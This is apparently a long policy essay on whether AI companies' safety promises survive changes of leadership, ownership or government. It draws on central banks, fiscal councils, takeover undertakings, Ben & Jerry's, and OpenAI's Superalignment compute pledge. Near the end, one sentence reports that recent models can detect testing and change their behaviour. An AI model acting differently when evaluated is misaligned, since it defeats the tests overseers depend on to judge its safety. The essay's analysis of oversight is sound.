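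The Senate confirmed Trump's choice, Kevin Warsh, in May by 54 votes to 45. In September the committee that sets interest rates raised them by a quarter of a percentage point. The vote was unanimous and the rise was the first in three years (Mueller, 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*). Trump called it "a raise against Trump" (Pringle, 2026, *It's a raise against Trump*) but continued to back Warsh. In October the committee left rates at 3.75 to 4 percent. Cook and one other member voted for another rise (Irwin, 2026, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*), while the White House was preparing a hearing on whether to dismiss Cook.

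A president who wanted lower rates appointed a new chair, Warsh, and rates went up. This is good evidence that the institution can stay independent after a hostile government chooses its leader, but it isn't clear why it did. Warsh has one of twelve votes and could not have forced a cut. Analysts also expected inflation of 3.6 percent, well above the 2 percent goal, and at that level most central bankers would consider raising rates, whoever appointed them. A harder test would be a year in which the economic case for raising or cutting rates was evenly balanced.

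### The power to dismiss

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided two cases about dismissals, with opposite results. In *Trump v. Cook*, five of the nine justices kept Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in office. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause". The majority held that judges can review the president's reasons, that a governor must first receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that these protections are constitutional. It reasoned that if any alleged misstep were enough for removal, governors would vote with that threat in mind.

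The majority said that "cause" requires "a substantial threshold", but did not define the term further or decide whether the allegations against Cook would meet that threshold. Trump was free to try again with a better procedure. In October he set up a committee of three of his own appointees to hear the case. Cook's lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made, and ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported that she would not attend. In early December 2026 she was still a governor, and the hearing was scheduled for December 14.

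The other case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Six justices ruled that the president can dismiss its commissioners for any reason. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that Congress had relied on to protect the heads of dozens of agencies from dismissal without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can't give this protection to members of any commission that writes binding rules for private parties, judges cases against them or takes them to court.

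The president's power to dismiss agency leaders is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants an American AI regulator to outlast the government that creates it. That power would cover an agency that could order a company to pause, because the agency would be enforcing the law against a private party. The Federal Reserve is exempt because the Supreme Court majority saw it as a successor to the national banks that Congress founded in 1791 and 1816, and an AI regulator would have no such predecessor. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception for now. The rulings concern federal officials, so they don't stop a company from letting private trustees make a decision.

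Congress could still require a minimum number of members, or the agreement of both parties' appointees, before an agency acts. Whether this would make AI safer depends on what happens when the agency can't act. If a company needs the agency's approval to release a dangerous model, it can't release the model while the agency has too few members. But if the company may release the model unless the agency objects, a president can disable the safeguard by leaving seats empty.

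The first two national banks in the United States each had a twenty-year charter. Congress let the first charter lapse in 1811, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the second in 1832. The regional Federal Reserve banks also began with twenty-year charters, but Congress made them permanent in 1927, several years before they ran out. Since then, opponents have needed to pass a law to abolish the system. A safety commitment that expires unless leaders renew it is likewise easier for a hostile successor to end than a permanent one.

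### Bodies that judge but cannot decide

Many independent bodies have no power except to publish. One example is the fiscal council, a group of experts who check a government's budget forecasts and report whether it is keeping its fiscal rules. In 2019 Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues compared countries with and without fiscal councils. They found that countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic official forecasts, and kept their fiscal rules more often. They called the evidence tentative because most of the councils were young and, as with fiscal rules, cause and effect are hard to separate.

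A government can remove such a critic quite easily. Hungary set up a fiscal council in 2008 with its own staff of analysts. Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, and the council soon criticised his government's budget plans. By the end of the year the government had taken away the council's staff. The reformed council had three members, including the heads of the central bank and the state audit office. Hungary would still have appeared on a list of countries with a fiscal council.

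George Osborne created Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010 to produce the government's official economic forecasts. In September 2022 a new prime minister from his own party, Liz Truss, and her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year. The OBR had offered to prepare a forecast, but Kwarteng did not ask for one for the announcement. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and the interest rate on government debt rose so fast that the Bank of England had to buy bonds to protect pension funds. Truss dismissed Kwarteng after three weeks and announced her own resignation six days later. By then the new chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, had abandoned most of the tax cuts.

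Lenders were reacting to the tax cuts as well as to the missing forecast, and forced selling by pension funds made the fall much worse. Nobody can say how lenders would have responded to the same plan with an OBR forecast. But politicians concluded that bypassing the OBR is dangerous, and Labour passed the Budget Responsibility Act after winning the 2024 election. The Treasury must now ask the OBR for an assessment before announcing measures that cost more than about 1 percent of GDP. If it doesn't ask, the OBR must produce one anyway. The Act exempts temporary measures in an emergency.

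In 2022 the OBR was weak because it needed a request for an assessment from the government it was supposed to check. Outside testers of AI models can have the same weakness when they depend on the company for access. Britain's remedy was to have the assessment happen without a request. The equivalent for an AI company would be to give the testers a standing right to examine any model above a certain size.

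Britain's Climate Change Committee has to look much further ahead. The Climate Change Act of 2008, which Parliament passed with almost no opposition, set a legal target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The committee recommends an emissions limit for each five-year period, more than a decade in advance. The government can choose another limit but must publish its reasons. The ministers who set a limit have nearly always left office by the time it applies, much like executives who promise to pause AI development one day. Each year the committee reports on progress, and the government has to reply.

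The arrangement's formal commitments survived changes of government well. Labour lost power in 2010, yet over the next eleven years a coalition and then Conservative governments accepted the committee's recommended limits. In 2019 Theresa May's government tightened the 2050 target to net zero. The country met its first three limits, though the 2008 recession and a shift away from coal made that easier. Action to meet the later ones was harder to secure. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court found that the government's plans fell short of what the Act required, and in 2023 Rishi Sunak delayed a ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035. The committee's chair also left in 2023, and the committee had no permanent chair for about two years.

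In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party returned to power. May called this a catastrophic mistake. Badenoch would need only an ordinary majority in Parliament, because a British parliament can't bind a later one. The cross-party agreement that had protected the Act for seventeen years ended well before most of the effort the Act requires was due.

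### What helped them survive

The table puts these cases side by side. Like the fiscal episodes, they are famous conflicts, so they can't show how often protection works.

| Institution | Challenger | What the challenger could do alone | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Bank of the United States | Jackson, 1832 | Veto a new charter | Lost its federal charter in 1836 |
| Hungary's fiscal council | Orbán, 2010 | Change its law and budget | Lost its staff |
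| Turkey's central bank | Erdoğan, 2019–21 | Dismiss governors by decree | Cut rates as he wished |
| Office for Budget Responsibility | Truss, 2022 | Not ask for a forecast | Gained stronger powers in 2024 |
| Federal Reserve | Trump, 2025–26 | Fill vacancies, with the Senate's consent | Raised rates in September 2026 |
| Climate Change Committee | Badenoch, 2025 | Nothing while in opposition | Still at work under the Act |

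Long, staggered terms helped the Federal Reserve because Trump needed vacancies to change its board, and Cook and Powell would not leave. But such terms work only if somebody enforces them. Turkey's central bank governors also had fixed terms, but neither the courts nor parliament stopped Erdoğan from ending them early. In the United States, protection came from judges, a senator in the president's own party, and Powell's willingness to stay in a job he had been expected to leave. The senator and Powell made personal choices that nobody designing an institution could have counted on.

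The source of funding also mattered. The Federal Reserve pays its costs from its own income, so neither the president nor Congress can cut off its funding. The Hungarian council depended on the state budget and lost its analysts within a year of annoying the government. Trustees or auditors whose budget an AI company sets every year would be more like the Hungarian council.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had no special constitutional status and no income of its own. It survived because lenders noticed within hours when the government bypassed it, and they could charge the government more to borrow. Few people would notice as quickly if an AI company stopped consulting its safety advisers, unless the company had promised this consultation to customers or insurers who could check that it happened.

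It may also help to leave a new government something it can legitimately change. New Zealand made its central bank independent in 1989, with an inflation target that the finance minister and the governor agreed in public. A government of the other party pushed back the deadline for meeting the target in 1990, and later governments widened the target range, raised its floor, and added then removed an employment goal. None of them took back control of interest rates. In Britain, the Conservatives opposed Labour's 1997 decision to let the Bank of England set rates, but accepted it in 2000, after nearly three years of low inflation. An AI company might similarly let a new chief executive publicly propose a different danger threshold, subject to the trustees' agreement, while the trustees still decide whether a model has crossed it. But successive leaders could loosen the threshold until it no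 longer required anything.

### Whether AI safety has a goal as clear as inflation

Independent central banks are easier to defend because anyone can see whether they are succeeding. Statisticians outside the bank publish the inflation rate every month, and households notice rising prices for themselves. In October 2026, Chairman Warsh told reporters that inflation had been above the Federal Reserve's goal for close to six years (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026), a miss that nobody could dispute or hide.

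The most obvious measure of AI safety, the absence of a catastrophe, is nearly useless. Suppose one company's practices carry a 1 percent chance of disaster each year and another's carry 0.1 percent. The careless company would have about a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster for ten years, compared with 99 percent for the careful one. Both would probably have spotless records, and the careless company could cite its own as proof that its critics had worried too much. By contrast, when a central bank aims for 2 percent inflation and delivers 5, its failure is clear within a year or two.

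Tests of dangerous abilities give results much sooner, but they measure danger only indirectly. Researchers can count how many virology questions a model answers correctly, but they still have to judge whether it would help a novice make a weapon. The company also often chooses the test, which is like a central bank designing its own price index. Such a bank would soon lose much of its credibility, even if it were honest.

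Procedure is easier to check, for instance whether a company tested a model before releasing it and gave the testers enough time. A company could score perfectly on such measures and still release something dangerous, but they are the closest equivalent to an inflation rate that an independent body could use now. They would also reveal skipped assessments, like Kwarteng's missing forecast, which are probably the most common way for leaders to avoid a judgement they don't want.

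Britain's climate targets suggest that clear measurement is not enough to keep a long-term promise credible. Emissions are about as measurable as inflation, and statisticians publish them every year, but a major party still turned against the Climate Change Act. Voters bear the cost of cutting emissions now, while most of the benefit comes later and goes largely to people in other countries. A pause in AI development would have the same problem, because the company would take losses immediately and nobody could see the benefit if the pause worked.

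The people who produce the measurement also need protection. In August 2025, a few weeks before he tried to dismiss Cook, Trump dismissed the head of the agency that publishes US employment and consumer price figures after a weak jobs report. An AI company that promised to pause when outside testers found a dangerous ability could similarly avoid pausing by replacing the testers, even if nobody could remove the trustees who would order the pause.

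## Company promises after takeovers and changes of chief executive

A buyer can replace a company's directors and chief executive on the day a takeover closes, whereas an election does not replace a central bank's leaders all at once. A company's earlier promises have been much more likely to survive when someone outside the buyer's control had a legal right to enforce them.

### Kraft and the Somerdale factory

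In September 2009 the American food company Kraft announced that it might bid for Cadbury, the British chocolate maker. Two years earlier, Cadbury had decided to close its Somerdale factory near Bristol and move the work to Poland. Kraft said it believed it could keep Somerdale open. It won control of Cadbury in February 2010 and announced about a week later that the factory would close, with the loss of around 400 jobs, according to Just Food.

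Irene Rosenfeld was Kraft's chief executive throughout, so no successor dropped this promise. Time inconsistency isn't an obvious explanation either, because Kraft said it learned only after the takeover how far Cadbury's move to Poland had gone. The Takeover Panel, which polices bids for British companies, accepted that Kraft had honestly believed its statement, but censured it in May 2010 for making the statement without knowing the details of Cadbury's plans. This was the Panel's first public censure in almost three years, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Takeover Panel censures Kraft over Cadbury bid* (2010), but the factory still closed in 2011.

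Kraft replied that it had "never made a promise or a commitment", only a "statement of belief" (Manufacturing Business Technology's *U.K. Criticizes Kraft On Cadbury*). This was a poor excuse to offer the workers, but it was legally sound, because they had no contract with Kraft and the Panel's rule covered only the accuracy of what bidders publish. Likewise, an AI company that writes that it "expects" to pause in some situation has told outsiders only what it believes it will do.

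### WhatsApp under Facebook

When Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in February 2014, both companies assured users that their privacy would not suffer. WhatsApp had promised to collect and share less data than Facebook did. In April, Jessica Rich, a director at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told both companies in a letter that WhatsApp must keep these promises "regardless of the acquisition". According to Hunton, a law firm, she also warned that the companies could be breaking consumer protection law if WhatsApp did not.

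In August 2016 WhatsApp changed its privacy policy so it could share users' phone numbers and other data with Facebook. Two campaign groups complained to the FTC within days. Jan Koum, a founder who had made the original promises, was still WhatsApp's chief executive, but the power to decide had moved to Facebook, its owner. Counting departures of chief executives would have missed this change. The economist David Kreps argued that owners protect a trusted name because they can resell it. That incentive did little to protect WhatsApp's users, since Facebook wanted to keep the company and could use the data itself.

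The European Commission fined Facebook €110 million in May 2017 for a different offence, misleading the regulator during its review of the WhatsApp takeover. Facebook had said that it could not automatically match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts, but the Commission found that Facebook knew in 2014 that this was possible, according to MacRumors' *Facebook Fined $122 Million for Misleading EU Regulators Over WhatsApp Deal* (2017). The fine was less than 1 percent of the $19 billion price that Facebook had announced for WhatsApp. Ireland's privacy regulator later fined WhatsApp €225 million for failing to explain clearly how it used people's data. The campaigner Max Schrems put that fine at 0.08 percent of the Facebook group's turnover, according to EPIC's *In re*.

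European privacy regulators persuaded Facebook to suspend some of the data sharing in late 2016. They relied on data protection law, which applied to WhatsApp regardless of who owned it or what it had promised in 2014, and which helped users more than those promises did.

### Undertakings that a regulator can enforce

In 2014 the American drug company Pfizer tried to buy its British rival AstraZeneca and made what it claimed was a legally binding "long term commitment to the U.K." Its chief executive then admitted to members of parliament that he planned job cuts. After this and the earlier Cadbury affair, the Takeover Panel wrote new rules, which took effect at the start of 2015 (Fortune (2016)).

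Under these rules a bidder can choose to give a post-offer undertaking, a binding promise about what it will do after the takeover. The bidder must state publicly at the start how long the undertaking lasts and which conditions would excuse the bidder from keeping it. Herbert Smith Freehills, the law firm that advised the Panel on the first such undertaking, explained that the wording must also be specific and objective. A bidder can still publish a statement of intention, which only has to be honest and reasonable when made. Kraft's statement about Somerdale would probably have been one of these.

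The Panel holds the right to enforce an undertaking. The bidder must send it written reports, and the Panel can require an independent supervisor to check them. If the bidder does not comply, the Panel can ask a court to order it to do so (Conventus Law, 2016).

The Japanese investment company SoftBank gave the first undertakings in July 2016, when it agreed to buy the chip designer Arm for £24 billion. It promised to at least double Arm's British workforce within five years, to employ more people abroad, and to keep the headquarters in Cambridge for the same period. Arm gave matching undertakings on jobs and the headquarters, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2016). On September 5, 2016, SoftBank published a count of Arm's staff that showed 1,749 people employed in Britain, which set the target at 3,498. Technical staff had to remain 76.7 percent of the total, so SoftBank could not meet the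 target with cheap, unskilled jobs (City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won “national interest” backing from Theresa May*).

Even under this wording, Arm could add staff by transferring them from SoftBank, and some of the people it added in the first year came that way (ITPro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out*). The undertakings expired in September 2021 without any public enforcement action by the Panel, which suggests that SoftBank kept them. Six months later, Arm announced that it might cut up to 15 percent of its staff, mostly in Britain and the United States. Arm had changed chief executive in February 2022, but the promise had already expired by then.

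SoftBank's good record doesn't show that the undertakings changed much. Arm was growing, and SoftBank said from the start that it wanted to invest in it. Bidders are likely to offer such undertakings only if they expect to keep them, and Herbert Smith Freehills predicted that the undertakings would remain rare. Pfizer, which wanted to cut jobs, abandoned its bid before the rules existed.

The buyer of an AI company could give similar undertakings about, for example, the size of its security team or outside testers' access to its models, because a supervisor could check both. A promise to pause when a model becomes dangerous would be less suited to such an undertaking, because danger is harder to verify than headcount and might appear after a five-year undertaking has expired.

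### The agreement that protected Ben & Jerry's

The Anglo-Dutch consumer goods company Unilever bought the Vermont ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, had used the company to campaign on poverty, the environment and military spending. To win the company, Unilever signed a merger agreement with unusual protections for this social mission. Unilever's lawyer, Ronald Soiefer, later remarked that "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," because the protections had no end date.

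The text, which Ben Cohen filed in court with the *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022), created a board of eleven. Seven were independent directors, who served one-year terms and chose the candidates for their own seats. Unilever, as the only shareholder, had to elect those candidates, and could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. Unilever had one seat, the chief executive had another, and an investment firm chose the other two directors.

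The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could block the chief executive's decisions on new products, ingredients, marketing and the use of the trademark if it reasonably judged that they would damage the brand. But Unilever chose the chief executive, after consulting two board members, and had final authority over the annual business plan.

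The agreement also specified who could sue over each promise. Individual directors could sue over the appointment and removal of directors. Two named people, acting jointly, could enforce the promises on jobs, wages and staying in Vermont, though this right would presumably be hard to use once either of them had died. Only the parties to the contract could enforce the clauses on the social mission, and those parties were Ben & Jerry's and the Unilever subsidiary that now owned it.

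For about twenty years this gap made little difference. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the independent directors prevented the closure of a Vermont factory and resisted cheaper ingredients. Unilever also paid the foundation more than $68 million over 24 years. Unilever changed chief executives several times in that period. But the activism was probably good for sales, so these years mainly show that successors will keep a promise that costs them little.

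### The disputes with Unilever and Magnum

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. This time the mission was expensive for its owner, Unilever, because several American states sold their investments in the company in response. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local businessman, Avi Zinger, who would keep selling in the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever, and the two sides settled in December. Unilever promised again to respect the board's authority and agreed to make payments to human rights groups and, in a later amendment, to a company that buys from Palestinian farmers. But the ice cream stayed on sale in the West Bank, so the board did not get the withdrawal it wanted.

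The directors sued again in November 2024. They alleged that Unilever had blocked four statements about the war in Gaza and later a post criticising Donald Trump. They also alleged that it had forced out Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with the directors. Unilever denied censoring the company and said Stever had resigned voluntarily, according to Stempel in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*.

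On December 6, 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept just under a fifth of the shares. According to the foundation's court filing, Magnum had told investors that the separation would not change Ben & Jerry's governance. Within ten days, Magnum had limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years of service, including years already served. The limit immediately ended the term of the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, a director since 2008, and required two others to leave by the end of the year. Magnum told another three to complete training, sign a new code of conduct and accept the new limits by December 23 or lose their seats (Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry’s Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025)). By late January, six of the eight directors had gone. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026)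 reported that the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

Magnum argues that it lawfully changed the rules on who may serve, and that this is different from removing directors. Nine years is also a common limit in Britain on how long a director can count as independent. The directors reply that the agreement contains no term limits and that disqualifying someone is a way of removing them. Their reading seems more natural, because an owner that can write new eligibility rules whenever it likes has little need for the power to dismiss directors.

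Mittal sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026, and in September Magnum called Mittal, the former chair, "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). If Magnum is right, it had a legitimate reason to want a new chair, but the agreement left that decision to the other independent directors.

### Who was allowed to sue

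On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. He held that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. The directors had argued that this would make their authority meaningless, because only Unilever, or a chief executive it had chosen, could take Unilever to court. Castel acknowledged that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue. But the agreement contained a complete list of the board's powers, and suing on the company's behalf was not on it (DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026)). Experienced lawyers on both sides had negotiated that list in 2000, so the omission is unlikely to have been careless.

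| Promise | Who could enforce it | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The board leads on the social mission and the brand | Ben & Jerry's, under its owner's control | The directors can't sue for the company |
| Unilever consults the board before replacing the chief executive | Ben & Jerry's, under its owner's control | Unilever replaced the chief executive in 2025 |
| Only independent directors can have an independent director removed | Individual directors | All the old directors have gone, but their challenge to the new eligibility rules continues |
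| Unilever makes the payments agreed in the settlement | The directors, who signed it | Claims over missed payments continue |

The claims that survived are those where the directors had rights of their own. The judge has only allowed these claims to proceed and has not ruled on their merits, as Magnum pointed out in a comment quoted by Mishra (2026) in *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*. One protection did work as written. The agreement binds the parties' successors, and the judge made Magnum the main defendant in Unilever's place, so the spin-off didn't cancel the promise.

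Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors: Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte. They have worked on civil rights, economic equality and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*), and may turn out to act independently of Magnum. Cohen says the company appointed them improperly, while a spokesperson says it followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*). Under that agreement, the independent directors fill their own vacancies. It included a fallback in case every independent director was lost during the takeover, but none for the permanent board.

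The company also plans to replace the foundation. The agreement guaranteed donations for only ten years. After that, they depended on the foundation's work remaining "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". In July 2026 the foundation warned that it might not be able to keep operating without its funding, although Magnum said it was still committed to paying (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

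An AI company's safety board could lose its authority over releases in the same way if the company's owner chose the chief executive, controlled the bylaws and was the only one able to enforce the board's rights. The board would need its own right to sue, money for lawyers, and a rule for filling its seats if every member left at once. Although the Ben & Jerry's agreement eventually failed, it may well have delayed the loss of the mission by two decades. Had there been no agreement, Unilever could have overruled Ben & Jerry's in 2021 without a lawsuit or a settlement.

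### What happened to climate targets that fell due

Cadbury, WhatsApp and Ben & Jerry's are famous failures, like most of the fiscal episodes. Corporate climate targets provide better statistics, because thousands of companies have set them with a number and a date. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. They found that 88 companies (9 percent) had missed their targets and that the targets of another 320 (31 percent) had disappeared. The other 61 percent apparently succeeded.

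A target disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had been met. Finnair, Finland's national airline, didn't mention its 2020 target in that year's financial statements and set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Some of the companies that went silent may have met their targets, but a company that succeeds has good reason to announce it. If most of the silent companies missed their targets, the true failure rate was nearer 40 percent than 9 percent.

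The press covered only three of the 88 open failures. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals after a company failed. Media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved significantly when the same targets were first announced. Companies therefore benefited from making the promise and suffered no visible penalty for breaking it, which is close to the worst case in the reputation models. However, the study could have missed a small penalty because it had only 88 failures, and investors may not have known about most of them.

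The 61 percent success rate probably overstates how well companies keep their promises. They chose their own targets, many of them modest, and the pandemic cut emissions in the year the targets fell due. A safety promise that came due during a race between AI companies would get no similar help from outside events. But a company that dropped a pledge to pause would get far more attention than an airline that dropped an emissions target.

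These totals also mix companies that had changed chief executive with companies that had not. The oil company BP went back on a promise both before and after such a change. In 2020 its chief executive, Bernard Looney, promised to cut oil and gas output by 40 percent by 2030. He reduced the cut to 25 percent in February 2023, after a year of very high energy prices. His successor, Murray Auchincloss, abandoned the cut two years later and planned to increase output instead.

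### Companies owned by foundations

A company can avoid a hostile buyer by having an owner that doesn't sell. In northern Europe, many companies belong to an industrial foundation, a non-profit body that usually receives a controlling stake from the founder and has no owners of its own. One of the largest is the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Using Danish data, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* that foundations' stakes changed hands much less often than those of other owners. They also found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour than other companies.

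Longer tenure could matter a good deal for a promise that may not be triggered for many years. If foundation ownership lowered the yearly chance of a chief executive's departure from 12 percent to 8 percent, 43 percent of the original chief executives would still be in office after ten years, instead of 28 percent. These rates are illustrative, and most of the original leaders would have left in either case.

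It is also unclear how much of the difference the foundations cause. A founder who gives a company to a foundation instead of selling it is already unusually concerned with its distant future, and probably hired managers who felt the same. Such a gift also makes more sense for a profitable company with little debt, which can manage without new shareholders' money. AI companies need enormous amounts of outside capital, so they may find it hard to copy the Danish model. The *Corrigendum* (2019) disclosed that nine industrial foundations helped to pay for the research. This is a reason to want a replication by other researchers, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

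## AI companies' promises across changes of leaders, owners and governments

AI companies' safety promises are recent, but many have already been through a change of leader, owner or government. Two scorecards are the closest equivalent to the compliance statistics for fiscal rules.

### What the scorecards measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 76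 percent of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. Companies did worst on securing their model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of them scored zero. (The paper gives this average as 22.9 percent in one place, but the scores it reports for individual companies imply 17.)

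A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did, and publishing details of security measures can help thieves. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta's work with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms keeps it from seeing some abuse.

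Inflection's low score may reflect a change of leadership. In March 2024, eight months after Inflection signed the commitments, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff. Inflection scored 37 percent, while the other six original signatories averaged 74 percent. Its new leaders may have cared less about the commitments, but Inflection had also stopped competing to build the most capable models and had fewer people left to write safety documents.

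The researchers stopped collecting evidence three weeks before the end of the Biden administration, which had obtained the commitments. Their scores therefore can't show whether companies became less careful about keeping them after that administration left office.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers nine companies and uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded them in six areas, using information on 37 indicators and deciding for themselves how to weight each one. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger limits.

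Like Anthropic, the other three companies had the same chief executive when they weakened the pledge as when they made it: Sam Altman at OpenAI, Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. So a change of chief executive can't explain these retreats, although people below that level did leave.

The institute has its own position on these questions, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute organised, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Another gives credit for answering the institute's survey, which four of the nine companies did not do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several reviewers are prominent advocates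 who share the institute's worries, and reported Mistral's complaint that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. These are reasons to be cautious about the letter grades, but they matter less for the finding on pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

Neither scorecard can show what a company will do when a distant trigger arrives, since a company that would never pause can get the same grade as one that would. The company may not even know whether the trigger has arrived. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect testing and change their behaviour. A company could therefore test its model honestly, publish everything, and still not learn that the model had reached the dangerous ability.

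### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then to the problem, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, wrote the announcement and led the team.

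*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and executives routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. In November 2023 Sutskever, then also a director, voted to dismiss Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and he and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Saunders (2024), a former member, told a Senate committee that the team's leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

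Turnover probably made the team's shortage of computing power worse. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about its budget, and five of them said that the shortage worsened after the fight over Altman's dismissal. But another source said that the team had been short of computing power from the beginning, when both its leaders were still in place. Altman was chief executive both when OpenAI made the promise and when executives refused the team's requests. The people who left had wanted OpenAI to keep the promise, but they had never had the power to make it do so.

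It was also unclear how much computing power OpenAI owed, and when. One source said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 5 percent a year or nearly everything in the fourth year. The timing matters a lot at a company that grows quickly. Suppose OpenAI's capacity doubled every year. By the start of the fourth year it would be eight times the 2023 level, so the company could deliver the whole promised amount with only 2.5 percent of that year's capacity. Waiting would let OpenAI keep the promise with a much smaller share of its capacity, but the research would come after several more generations of models.

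In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators asked OpenAI how it was honouring the promise. The company replied that it would continue to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research over several years, according to NDTV, and Altman added that this meant safety efforts across the entire company. The original announcement expected other teams to contribute, but specifically to controlling superintelligence. Safety in general also includes work such as stopping today's chatbots from giving dangerous advice. The broader description let OpenAI count much more of its existing work, which had much the same effect as rewriting the promise. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can't formally have missed its deadline yet.

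The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported in September 2026 that the company's expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what is used to run the models it covers. The percentage matches OpenAI's 2023 promise, but it is a share of a different total and goes to supervising current models, so it can't show whether OpenAI kept that promise. It suggests that the company was still willing to devote substantial computing power to safety more than two years after Sutskever and Leike left.

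### DeepMind under Google

When Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained promises that Google would set up an ethics board and that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that a further agreement gave the board control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. That would make it one of the earliest AI safety promises tied to a distant future event. The companies published neither the full terms nor the names of the board's members, so outsiders could do little to check the board's work.

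DeepMind's founders spent years seeking stronger protection. Their proposals included a partial spin-off from Google and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. The talks failed in 2021. Invezz (2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

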